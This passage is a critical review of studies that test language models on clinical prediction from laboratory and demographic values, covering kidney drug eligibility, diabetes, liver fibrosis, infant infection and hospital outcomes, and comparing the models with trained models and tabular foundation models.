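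An older experiment by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction*, tested how adding reference ranges to the prompt affected GPT-4's predictions. They gave the model the laboratory results of 217 patients with COVID-19 in Wuhan and 247 intensive-care patients in Boston, and asked how likely each was to die in hospital. They ran the prompt with bare numbers, with units, with reference ranges, and with both units and ranges.

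| Added to the prompt | Wuhan: AUROC | Wuhan: unusable answers | Boston: AUROC | Boston: unusable answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.736 | 70% | 0.627 | 76% |
| Units | 0.878 | 21% | 0.653 | 51% |
| Ranges | 0.836 | 3% | 0.683 | 10% |
| Units and ranges | 0.878 | 5% | 0.710 | 9% |

With both additions, AUROC rose by 19% in relative terms in Wuhan and by 13% in Boston. (The 70% in the table is probably a copying error. The paper prints it as 69.83%, which no whole number of 217 patients can produce, and the same figure appears elsewhere in the paper as that prompt's score on a different measure. The Boston figure of 76% works out at exactly 188 of 247 patients.)

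In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 misjudged a normal result when the prompt gave no units. The patient's total protein fell from 73.2 to 64.3 grams per litre, which is normal throughout. GPT-4 assumed a normal range of 6.4 to 8.3, which is correct for grams per *deci*litre, and called the last value "below normal", even though 64.3 is far above that range. Once the prompt gave the unit, GPT-4 used a range of 64 to 83 and got it right.

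Reference ranges don't determine whether a patient will die, so adding them can't have turned this prediction task into a rule task. The most likely explanation is that they supplied missing facts. But part of the gain in AUROC may come from the scoring. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4 that it could reply "I do not know", and they counted that reply as a risk of 50%. If most of the unusable answers in Boston were such replies, and they were equally common among survivors and non-survivors, then about 58% of the pairs that AUROC compares were ties (0.76²). With units and ranges, fewer than 1% were ties. GPT-4's risk estimates may have improved, or it may mainly have given an estimate more often. The Wuhan results suggest that answering more often doesn't explain the whole gain, since units alone gave a higher AUROC than ranges alone despite leaving many more answers unusable.

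This result is from early 2024, and the model tested is now several generations old. It is a good reason to include units and ranges in a prompt, which takes almost no effort, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much current models would benefit.

### Stated and unstated criteria for kidney drugs

In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models with a prompt that gave some numeric criteria and left out others. They used 100 synthetic patients with chronic kidney disease, each with a complete set of laboratory values and a list of current medicines. The models had to name any kidney-protecting drug the patient should have been taking but wasn't. In May 2026, the researchers ran every case three times on each of four models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek R1.

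The estimated filtration rate, or eGFR, measures how well the kidneys clean the blood, and a value below 15 means kidney failure. The urine albumin ratio, in milligrams per gram, measures how much protein the kidneys leak.

The study covered three groups of drugs. For SGLT2 inhibitors, the prompt stated an albumin ratio of at least 200. For finerenone, it stated a ratio of at least 300, an eGFR of at least 25 and a potassium level of at most 4.8. For RAS inhibitors, a family of blood-pressure drugs, it stated only that they were "indicated for CKD with albuminuria", meaning a ratio of at least 30. The answer key also used two rules for RAS inhibitors that the prompt left out. It allowed potassium up to 5.5 and counted patients with an eGFR below 15 as eligible to start the drug, even if they were on dialysis.

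Seventy-five of the patients had 105 missing drugs between them, and the other 25 were decoys with nothing missing. The table shows how many of the missing drugs each model found, using its majority answer over the three runs.

| Missing drug | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGLT2 inhibitor (36) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Finerenone (34) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
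| RAS inhibitor, eGFR 15 or above (15) | 100% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| RAS inhibitor, eGFR below 15 (20) | 55% | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| – not on dialysis | 11 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| – on dialysis | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Because the prompt stated the thresholds, Yeh and colleagues think the models achieved the near-perfect results in the first two rows mainly by following instructions. They don't take these results as evidence of clinical reasoning.

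That is a sensible reading, but the study can't confirm it because every prompt included the cut-offs. The prompt also included an instruction to follow the 2024 guideline from KDIGO, an international kidney-disease organisation, whose criteria are looser than the prompt's. KDIGO recommends SGLT2 inhibitors for people with diabetes and kidney disease at an eGFR of 20 or more, whatever their albumin ratio, and it supports finerenone from a ratio of 30 instead of 300. Any diabetic patient who qualified under the prompt's cut-offs therefore also qualified under KDIGO's, so a model that ignored the cut-offs and recalled the guideline would have found the same missing drugs. A patient with diabetes, an eGFR of 40 and an albumin ratio of 100 would show which criteria a model was using, since KDIGO would recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor but the patient would not qualify under the prompt's rule.

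The models disagreed widely on patients with an eGFR below 15, but Yeh and colleagues do not call the low scores clinical errors. KDIGO recommends starting RAS inhibitors only at an eGFR of 15 or above and makes no graded recommendation either way below that. The researchers wrote their own rule for this range to see what the models would do. The evidence for the answer key was also weak for patients on dialysis, because two of the trials it cited had excluded them. With all 20 of these cases removed, every model found between 96.5% and 100% of the missing drugs.

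The models also hadn't overlooked the drug, since all 48 replies that didn't recommend it gave a reason. GPT-5.4 recommended it to all patients except those on dialysis, on the grounds that slowing kidney disease is no longer the aim once dialysis has begun. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld it from most of the patients who were not on dialysis, citing dangerous potassium levels, sudden kidney injury or effects on blood pressure and circulation. These policies are defensible, but two of DeepSeek's replies cited a KDIGO recommendation that doesn't exist.

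The prompt contained conflicting instructions in these cases. Its albumin criterion, read literally, covered all 20 patients, but the guideline that the models were supposed to follow covered none of them. Grok mostly applied the stated criterion, while Gemini and DeepSeek mostly did not. So a number in the prompt doesn't reliably override a model's knowledge of the patient's condition, and its influence varies between models.

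The potassium results fit the same pattern. When the prompt stated finerenone's limit of 4.8, the models recommended the drug to every eligible patient with a potassium level between 4.6 and 4.8. The prompt did not state the limit of 5.5 for RAS inhibitors, and Gemini and DeepSeek each recommended a RAS inhibitor to one of the seven eligible patients between 5.1 and 5.5. The comparison is imperfect because seven patients are very few, and many kidney specialists would lower a potassium level above 5 before starting a RAS inhibitor.

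The repeat runs used a temperature of 0, the setting that should make a model's output as predictable as possible. Even so, identical prompts did not always produce identical lists of missing drugs:

| Agreement between runs | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same list in all three runs | 82% | 81% | 89% | 60% |
| Average overlap between two runs | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

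The overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. For five patients, DeepSeek gave three different lists in three runs.

The study's main weakness is that one kidney specialist designed the rules and the answer key and did most of the grading. GPT-5.4 also drafted the grades for all four models, including itself. Its role in grading matters most for the finding that GPT-5.4 made no reasoning errors in 100 cases, while DeepSeek made at least one error in 27 cases. It matters less for the counts of missing drugs, which the specialist checked.

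### Listed criteria and real diabetes records

Real records are much less tidy. *Real-world performance of open-source large language models in diabetes diagnosis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of open models on the discharge summaries of 11,329 patients with diabetes from a large hospital in Changsha, China. The models had to determine whether each patient had diabetic kidney disease and whether they had metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease.

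Both conditions have numeric definitions. Diabetic kidney disease requires a raised urine albumin level for more than three months, with other kidney diseases excluded. Metabolic syndrome requires at least three of five criteria: a large waist, high blood sugar, high blood pressure, high triglycerides, and low HDL cholesterol.

The researchers compared four prompts, each written in Chinese and in English. The simplest contained only the question. The second pointed the model to a standard guideline, the third listed the criteria, and the fourth told the model to reason step by step before answering.

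The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is high only when both are high. The best F1 for kidney disease was 0.570, from DeepSeek-R1 with the guideline prompt. The best for metabolic syndrome was 0.650, from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the listed criteria. Answering "yes" for every patient would have scored 0.35 for kidney disease and 0.50 for metabolic syndrome, because 21% and 33% of the patients had those labels, respectively.

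Listing the criteria had no consistent effect. For kidney disease, the two simpler prompts generally did better than the two detailed ones. For metabolic syndrome, listing the criteria gave the best single result, and step-by-step reasoning gave the best average.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise patterns well but struggle to apply rules. They contrast these scores with the F1 of 0.951 that DeepSeek-V3 achieved for naming the type of diabetes when given only the question. That contrast is weaker than it looks because about 90% of those patients had type 2 diabetes. The 0.951 is an average weighted by group size, so a program that always answered "type 2" would have scored 0.86.

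Missing data is a bigger problem with reading the study as a test of rules. The models received free text instead of a table, and when the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 extract the values it was using, it found no albumin ratio in 64% of the records and no 24-hour albumin measurement in 59%. A model can't compare a missing value with a cut-off, however the prompt is worded. A summary of one hospital stay is also unlikely to show that albumin had been high for three months.

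The labels are the other problem. The researchers assigned them by searching the admission diagnosis for keywords, not by applying the criteria to the laboratory values, and then removed that field from the text that the models saw. The label therefore records whether a doctor wrote the diagnosis down. Since every patient had diabetes, each already met the blood-sugar criterion for metabolic syndrome, and high blood pressure and high triglycerides would be enough to complete the diagnosis. If the doctor treated both without writing "metabolic syndrome", a model that applied the rule correctly would be marked wrong.

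This makes it hard to interpret the finding that half of DeepSeek-R1's final answers were wrong among patients for whom it had itself counted three or more criteria. Yang and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in reasoning, in which the model counts enough criteria and then answers "no". That may explain some of the errors, but in other cases the model may have correctly answered "yes" and been marked wrong because the record had no such diagnosis. The model also wrongly answered "yes" in 22% of the cases with fewer than three criteria, which is harder to excuse.

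The study shows roughly how well open models can recover recorded diagnoses from incomplete Chinese hospital notes, but it is poor evidence about whether a model can apply a stated cut-off to a complete row of values. The prompt listed criteria for the models to follow, but their answers were scored against doctors' notes, so a model would have scored best by predicting what the doctor wrote.

### Do models obey a stated number?

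None of these four medical studies changed a stated cut-off while keeping the patients the same. Two studies from outside medicine come closer to this test, and their results are mixed.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from a lung cancer study. Each row had an adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical significance corrected for the large number of genes tested. One prompt asked for every gene with a value of 0.05 or less, and another for every gene above 0.05 and up to 0.10. This is a pure rule task, since the model only has to compare the numbers in one column with the stated limits. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

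GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored 1.00 on the stricter cut-off, but no gene in the table met it, so the correct answer was an empty list. In the band from 0.05 to 0.10, which contained 35 genes, the Jaccard index for overlap with the correct list was 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.00 for Claude. The ten runs were almost identical, so the mistakes were consistent.

Gemini probably ignored the upper limit of 0.10 and returned all 127 genes in the table with a value between 0.05 and 0.15. Its list contained all 35 correct genes and many others, and its score of 0.28 matches 35 divided by 127. Claude's problem may have been different. In another task on the same data, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, which looks more like trouble reading the table than trouble comparing numbers.

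Filtering a long table is harder than checking one patient's value, so these scores probably understate how well the same models would classify a single HbA1c value. They still show that a model can fail to apply a clearly stated cut-off, and that a researcher who tests only one cut-off may not notice.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied a different kind of number, the confidence a model needs before it answers. The prompts asked trivia questions and told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below a stated threshold. A model that follows this instruction should abstain more often as the threshold rises. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading systems.

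The threshold had little effect in these models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", and by 5.5 points without that line. Adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Anyone who tested only one threshold with that line in the prompt might therefore have attributed the high abstention rate to the threshold.

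This threshold applies to the model's confidence in its own answer, which a small model may estimate poorly, whereas a medical cut-off applies to a value already in the prompt. Moon also ran a test closer to the medical case, in which the prompt stated both the threshold and the probability that a proposed answer was correct. If the stated probability was 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46.

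Larger models seem to respond to a stated threshold. Moon cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

Moon also had a program, rather than the models, apply the threshold. The program adjusted each small model's confidence using questions with known answers, then accepted only replies whose adjusted confidence was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

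## How well do models predict a diagnosis that the numbers do not settle?

A perfect score is impossible on a prediction task, and nobody knows the highest possible score in advance. An AUROC of 0.75 could be close to the best achievable from the available values, or it could be poor. To find out, researchers have to compare the model with other methods, such as an established score, a trained model or a panel of doctors, using the same values from the same patients. The study with the most impressive main result did not make this comparison.

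### GPT-4 and liver scarring

Njei and colleagues, whose sample patient had a FIB-4 of 2.89, did that study with data from NHANES, a US national health survey that includes blood tests and liver scans. Of the 15,560 participants in the 2017–2020 round, they kept 162 adults with fatty liver disease, complete data and no other known cause of liver disease. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same seven variables for each person as for the sample patient (age, body-mass index and five blood results). In the zero-shot prompt, they asked for the probability of advanced fibrosis (stage 3 or 4, where 4 is the highest) and gave no formula or cut-off.

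| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) |
| Sensitivity | 84% (71–95%) | 91% (79–100%) |
| Specificity | 86% (80–92%) | 82% (76–89%) |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Njei and colleagues don't report how many of the 162 people had advanced fibrosis, but their other figures imply a number. If the share is *p*, GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity give

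$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.84p}{2 \times 0.84p + 0.16p + 0.14(1-p)}$$

Setting this equal to 0.70 gives a *p* of 0.20. The GPT-3.5 figures give the same value, and 32 cases among 162 people reproduce every sensitivity, specificity and F1 in the table. GPT-4 therefore flagged about 45 people, 27 of them correctly, for a positive predictive value of 60%. GPT-3.5 found two more cases and produced five more false positives, but these differences are far too small to rank the two models.

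An AUROC of 0.91 would be remarkable for predicting advanced fibrosis from seven routine numbers. Its credibility depends mostly on how the researchers determined which patients had the condition.

### A reference standard that used the same blood values

The survey had no biopsies, so Njei and colleagues estimated each person's stage in two steps. They first sorted people into low, indeterminate and high risk using FIB-4 and a similar formula, the NAFLD fibrosis score. They then assigned a stage from the liver scan, counting 8 to 14 kPa as stage 3 and 15 kPa or more as stage 4. The models received all four values used to calculate FIB-4.

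The paper doesn't explain how the two steps fit together. In the usual clinical pathway, a patient with a low FIB-4 doesn't get a scan. If the study worked like that, nobody with a low FIB-4 could be a case, whatever a scan would have shown, and a model could score well just by reproducing FIB-4. The Stockholm clinic's figures give an idea of how large the effect could be. FIB-4 missed 27 of the 41 patients there with stiff livers. A reference standard that counted those 27 as healthy would leave 14 cases, all with an elevated FIB-4, and the sensitivity of FIB-4 would rise from 34% to 100%.

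The correlation of −0.53 between platelet count and what the paper calls fibrosis severity suggests that blood values did influence the labels. *Comparison of blood-based liver fibrosis scores in the Mount Sinai Health System* (Chen, Petrazzini and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.11 between liver stiffness and the full FIB-4 score in the same survey. The comparison is rough, because the second figure covers adults with and without fatty livers, and "fibrosis severity" might mean FIB-4 itself.

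GPT-4's answers also follow FIB-4 closely in the five examples that Njei and colleagues print. The FIB-4 column below is calculated from the values in those examples.

| Age | Platelets | AST | ALT | FIB-4 | GPT-4's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 200 | 22 | 25 | 0.99 | 12.1% |
| 50 | 150 | 40 | 35 | 2.25 | 42.7% |
| 63 | 175 | 38 | 40 | 2.16 | 47.5% |
| 72 | 135 | 35 | 32 | 3.30 | 55.9% |
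| 60 | 110 | 55 | 60 | 3.87 | 78.3% |

GPT-4 and FIB-4 agree on which patient is at higher risk in nine of the ten possible pairs of these patients. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was doing something close to FIB-4, because there are only five examples and any sensible estimate would rise with the same values. But if it was, and the labels came partly from FIB-4, we should expect a high AUROC.

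The fourth row repeats the sample patient and the reply, but gives the age as 72 instead of 63. Someone probably copied the age wrongly. It is also possible that GPT-4 gave the same reply for both ages, even though its explanation mentions advanced age first. Readers can't tell which age the model received, or how the 162 participants relate to a "synthetic validation dataset" of patient profiles mentioned in the methods section.

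### How FIB-4 did in the same survey

Njei and colleagues conclude that the language models outperformed FIB-4, but the AUROCs they cite for FIB-4, 0.80 to 0.86, come from other publications about other patients. They could have compared the two directly, because they included only people with a FIB-4 score. They report the average score of these 162 people (1.0) but no AUROC for FIB-4 in this group.

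The nearest substitute comes from Chen and colleagues, who used the same survey round. They also tested SAFE, a newer score designed for fatty liver disease that adds body-mass index and the blood protein globulin.

| AUROC for a liver stiffness of at least | 8 kPa | 10 kPa | 14 kPa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,557 adults: FIB-4 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All adults: SAFE | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
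| 829 with likely fatty liver disease: FIB-4 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Likely fatty liver disease: SAFE | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

(SAFE was available for slightly fewer people.)

FIB-4 did much worse here than in the publications that Njei and colleagues cite. GPT-4 had roughly the same information as these scores. To reach 0.91 where a purpose-built formula reached 0.69, it would have had to pick up a great deal that liver researchers had missed in a few blood values. It's more likely that something about the labels or the sample made the task easier.

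In Chen and colleagues' fatty liver group, however, 21.6% had a stiffness of 8 kPa or more and 13.0% had 10 kPa or more. The implied 20% in the GPT-4 study is close to the first figure, which suggests that the scan strongly influenced who counted as a case. Strict screening with FIB-4 should have left fewer cases, because only about a quarter of Chen and colleagues' group scored above 1.3. The match also suggests that "advanced fibrosis" in the GPT-4 study means a stiffness of roughly 8 kPa, which Chen and colleagues count as stage 2.

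The sample is odd too. Of 604 people who met the criteria for fatty liver disease, 442 were excluded because they were missing at least one value, leaving 162. Chen and colleagues found 829 people with complete blood results in the same survey, even though they set a stricter limit for liver fat. If the values weren't missing at random, those 162 people may have been unusually easy to classify.

Two smaller problems affect how well the results would apply in a clinic. The researchers chose the decision thresholds on the same people they used for scoring, so the sensitivities and specificities, though not the AUROCs, are probably too high. With only 32 cases, each one that a threshold detects by chance adds about three percentage points to sensitivity. The researchers also sent patients to the models in batches of 20, so a model could rank them against each other, which it couldn't do with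 a single patient.

GPT-4's AUROC of 0.91 is best treated as unconfirmed for now. Calculating the AUROC of FIB-4 in the same 162 people would take a few minutes and would largely show whether GPT-4 improved on it. If FIB-4 also scored around 0.9, GPT-4 added nothing to it.

### Heart disease, with 30 test patients

Conventional models did far better than language models in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026). The public data set has 1,190 patients with 11 values each, including age, cholesterol, chest pain type and exercise test results. The researchers fitted four conventional models to 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest, about 238 people. They tested the language models, which they identify only as GPT and Gemini, on 30 patients, half of them with heart disease.

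| | Test patients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | about 238 | 92.8% |
| XGBoost | about 238 | 92.3% |
| Support vector machine | about 238 | 87.8% |
| Logistic regression | about 238 | 84.1% |
| GPT, zero-shot | 30 | 66.7% |
| Gemini, zero-shot | 30 | 60.0% |

GPT was correct for 20 of 30 patients (66.7%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 81%. The lower end is no better than a coin toss, and the upper end slightly overlaps the interval for logistic regression, about 79% to 88%. GPT was therefore very probably worse than the random forest and probably worse than logistic regression, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Gemini was correct for two fewer patients than GPT, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

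The type of error is more informative than the accuracy. Both language models caught 14 of the 15 patients with heart disease, but GPT also flagged 9 of the 15 healthy ones and Gemini flagged 11, so both labelled most patients as ill. A poorly placed decision threshold could cause this even if a model ranked the patients quite well. Maliha and Kabir asked only for a yes-or-no label, so they couldn't calculate an AUROC to check how well the language models ranked patients.

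The two groups of models also had different inputs. The trained models used the original table, while GPT and Gemini read short clinical reports that a language model had written from it. When the researchers had a model convert the reports back into numbers, only 45% matched the table in every field. The printed example appears to make a serious error by describing the patient's type 4 chest pain as "typical angina". The researchers' own list of the four types puts typical angina first and "asymptomatic" last, so type 4 should mean that the patient had no chest pain. The study tests the rewriting and the prediction together, and some of the shortfall probably comes from errors introduced by the rewriting.

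### Serious infections in young infants

A much larger comparison comes from a children's emergency department in Split, Croatia. Šimunović, Pogorelić and Markić (2025) and their colleagues collected the records of 742 infants under 90 days old who were admitted to hospital. At that age, a serious bacterial infection, such as meningitis or pneumonia, is hard to tell from a viral infection. According to the discharge letters, 126 of the infants (17%) had a serious bacterial infection.

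The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify these infants from laboratory results and basic facts such as age, sex and temperature. They also tested two trained models, logistic regression and CatBoost (which combines many small decision trees), and a simple points system called Lab-Score. Five paediatricians judged the same data without seeing the children. The counts below are approximate because the published figures are averages over five groups of patients.

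| | Infections found (of 126) | False alarms (of 616) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab-Score | 29 | 32 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 68 | 31 |
| Logistic regression | 82 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 107 |
| Paediatricians, majority vote | 87 | 114 |
| Best single paediatrician | 94 | 197 |

(The paper gives two sensitivities for Lab-Score, 23% in the text and 52% in a table. Only the first is consistent with its other figures, so the count of 29 uses that one.)

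The language models performed between the two trained models, logistic regression and CatBoost. GPT-4o found as many infections as logistic regression and raised 22 fewer false alarms. Gemini found 14 fewer infections than CatBoost and raised slightly more false alarms, so CatBoost was clearly better at a similar number of false alarms. GPT-4o and CatBoost are harder to compare, since GPT-4o found more infections but raised over three times as many false alarms. The researchers don't report AUROCs, which would have shown how well each method ranked the infants, regardless of how readily it flagged infection.

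Logistic regression may have been a weak baseline here. In each round, it was fitted with 60 variables on about 590 infants, of whom only about 100 had an infection. With fewer than two cases per variable, a model easily picks up chance patterns. CatBoost handles this better, but its result is slightly inflated because Šimunović and colleagues tuned its settings on the same patients they used to score it. They acknowledge this, and CatBoost was nearly as good before tuning.

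The language models in the table also received all of each infant's laboratory results, while the trained models received only the 60 selected variables. With only those 60, GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly worse overall and Claude did about the same.

The reference standard has a milder version of the liver study's problem, because doctors wrote the discharge diagnoses after seeing blood results like the ones the models received. An infant with high inflammation markers may therefore have been more likely to get the label. This would help all the methods, though, with no obvious advantage for the language models over CatBoost. The records came from the hospital's own system, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Of the three disease studies, this one provides the most convincing evidence that a general language model can get useful information from laboratory values.

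### When there is plenty of local data

The case for trained models is strongest in hospitals with thousands of past patients. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, used records from two such hospitals. The task was to predict whether, within 24 hours, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville would go home, or an emergency patient at a Boston hospital would move to intensive care. The full data sets had 28,880 and 393,576 records respectively, and the language models made predictions for a random 1,500 from each.

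| AUROC | Going home (Nashville) | Intensive care (Boston) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Trained model (CatBoost) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

GPT-3.5 was barely better than guessing. In Nashville, the choice of variables may be part of the reason. Besides demographic details, the prompt contained 15 measures from the hospital's audit log, which records how staff use the electronic record. CatBoost could learn from past patients which kinds of staff activity come before a discharge, but a general language model's training text probably contains very little about that.

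This can't explain the Boston result, where the variables included vital signs, age and recent hospital visits. The treatment of missing data may have contributed. Brown and colleagues replaced missing numbers with −1, assuming that a busy clinician wouldn't do anything more sophisticated. CatBoost can learn that −1 means "not measured", whereas GPT-4 had to infer what a blood pressure of −1 meant. Both GPT models are also old now, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggested that the gap would narrow.

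The gap has narrowed since. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. Its latest version, from April, covers 15 language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. One of its data sets is MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from the same Boston hospital. The tasks were to predict whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a discharged patient would return within 30 days. Some of the figures below come from an earlier version, from 2025, which has a fuller table of results.

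| AUROC, structured data only | Death in hospital | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt with in-context examples | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1, improved prompt | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Best model trained on 10 patients | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best model trained on all patients | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The best models trained on all the data did much better than every language model. With only ten training patients, five of whom had the outcome, the two approaches were about equal. GPT-4o scored 0.86, higher than every model trained on ten patients. Zhu and colleagues call this a zero-shot result, but the prompt included in-context examples. Without them, GPT-4o scored 0.76, below the best ten-patient model's 0.80. The standard deviations are about 4 points for the 0.86 and 6 points for the 0.80, so even GPT-4o's lead with examples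 could be due to chance.

Some of the trained models in the benchmark were surprisingly weak. XGBoost, a popular method for tables, scored only 0.65 for death in hospital after training on all the patients, and CatBoost scored 0.71. The models that reached 0.92 or more were neural networks designed for sequences of measurements. GPT-5 beat the fully trained XGBoost model, but this probably reflects how the benchmark presented the time series to XGBoost. XGBoost reached 0.90 in another study of deaths in MIMIC-IV (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026, in *MedJev*). The prediction times and variables may differ between the studies, but those differences probably don't explain all of the 0.25 gap.

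Ten patients can also be enough to train an accurate model. On the benchmark's other data set, of COVID-19 patients from Wuhan, CatBoost predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.99 after training on ten examples, while GPT-4o reached 0.97 at best. When a few measurements separate the groups almost completely, a trained model needs few examples to find them, and a language model's medical knowledge gives it no advantage.

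GPT-5 scored 0.98 for predicting death in hospital from written notes and 0.81 from tables, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two formats. The notes were discharge summaries, written when the outcome was already known, so the task was closer to reading the outcome than predicting it. In a stricter test on a different set of patients, using only notes from the first 24 hours, GPT-5 scored 0.90. Even those notes include a doctor's opinion of how ill the patient is, which a table of values lacks.

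### When there are only a few patients to learn from

A hospital studying a rare disease may have 20 past patients instead of 20,000. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested this situation directly. They used three data sets:

- death within 30 days among 1,205 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection
- spread to the lymph nodes in 462 patients with stomach cancer
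- which of two types of acute leukaemia 584 patients had

They gave each method 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes and tested it on 400 others, then repeated this with nine different training groups. The conventional methods were fitted to those patients. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received the same patients as solved examples in the prompt, so this was a few-shot test, unlike the liver study.

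With fewer than about 50 training patients, the language models outperformed the conventional methods on average. With ten, the language models' AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The difference in performance was statistically significant at 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, but only at 10 for leukaemia.

To find out where the advantage came from, Bigan and Dufour removed everything that gave the numbers a medical meaning. They replaced names like "Creatinine" with codes like "C1", rescaled the values, called the outcomes 0 and 1, and described each patient as a "sample". The statistical patterns stayed the same, but the language models' advantage disappeared. So the advantage came from prior medical knowledge, for example about creatinine and sepsis, rather than from a better ability to learn from ten rows of numbers.

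The language models' results also varied less with the choice of training patients than those of the conventional methods, with a standard deviation across the nine groups that was 2 to 15 times smaller. If it hardly matters which ten patients are in the prompt, the model probably isn't learning much from them. A test with no examples would have shown how much the examples contributed, but every test in the study used at least ten.

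Removing only the units made no difference, which seems to contradict the COVID-19 experiment, where units greatly improved GPT-4's predictions. The solved examples may explain the difference, since a model given ten plausible creatinine values can infer the unit. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4.

The result is less general than it sounds. With ten training patients, the sepsis and leukaemia groups sometimes contained only one patient with the rarer outcome, and no statistical method can learn much from one case. Bigan and Dufour also own shares in a company that develops predictive models. However, they chose data sets published after the language models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised the answers. They also included two strong modern alternatives, TabPFN and TabICL, in the comparison.

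Those two are tabular foundation models. Given labelled rows and a new row, they predict the new row's label without further training, a little like a language model with solved examples in its prompt. They were trained on huge numbers of artificial tables instead of text, so they are good at finding patterns in numbers but have no medical knowledge.

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, used a newer version, TabPFN-3 Plus, to estimate how many labelled rows a language model's knowledge is worth. Their benchmark, TabLens, includes 32 real data sets from medicine and other fields. The language models saw no labelled rows. Averaged over all 32, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.72 and Qwen3-14B had 0.69, compared with 0.73 for TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labelled rows. (The figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to two points, and put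 TabPFN slightly further ahead.)

On the 24 older data sets, TabPFN-3 Plus's AUROC rose from 0.77 with 16 labelled rows to 0.85 with 64, overtaking every language model. The language models improved with the first few examples but levelled off at around 16 examples. As in Bigan and Dufour's study, much of their performance depended on the meaning of the columns. Removing the column names and the task description lowered the zero-shot AUROC of the four larger models by 0.10 to 0.14.

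One scoring decision favours the language models. When an AUROC was below 0.5, Grushina and colleagues replaced it with one minus that value, reasoning that a user could reverse the predictions, but a user with no labelled patients cannot know that the predictions are backwards. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random would average above 0.5. The rule also weakens the paper's test of whether the models beat guessing, because no data set can score below 0.5. The averages of around 0.7 are too high for the rule to explain fully, but the true zero-shot figures may be somewhat lower.

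The number of patients a trained model needs to overtake a language model varies by problem. It was below 10 for the Wuhan deaths, about 16 on average in TabLens and up to about 50 for sepsis and stomach cancer. In the infant study, logistic regression was still slightly behind GPT-4o after training on nearly 600 patients. A hospital can estimate its own number by training a model on increasing numbers of its patients and checking when it overtakes the language model. It needs a separate group of patients with known outcomes to test both models.

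### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 on prediction from laboratory and demographic values. The strongest general models with published results are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were tested in ClinicRealm. Even papers from October 2026 tested small or older models. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B read hospital records as text without solved examples, and both performed far worse than every trained model.

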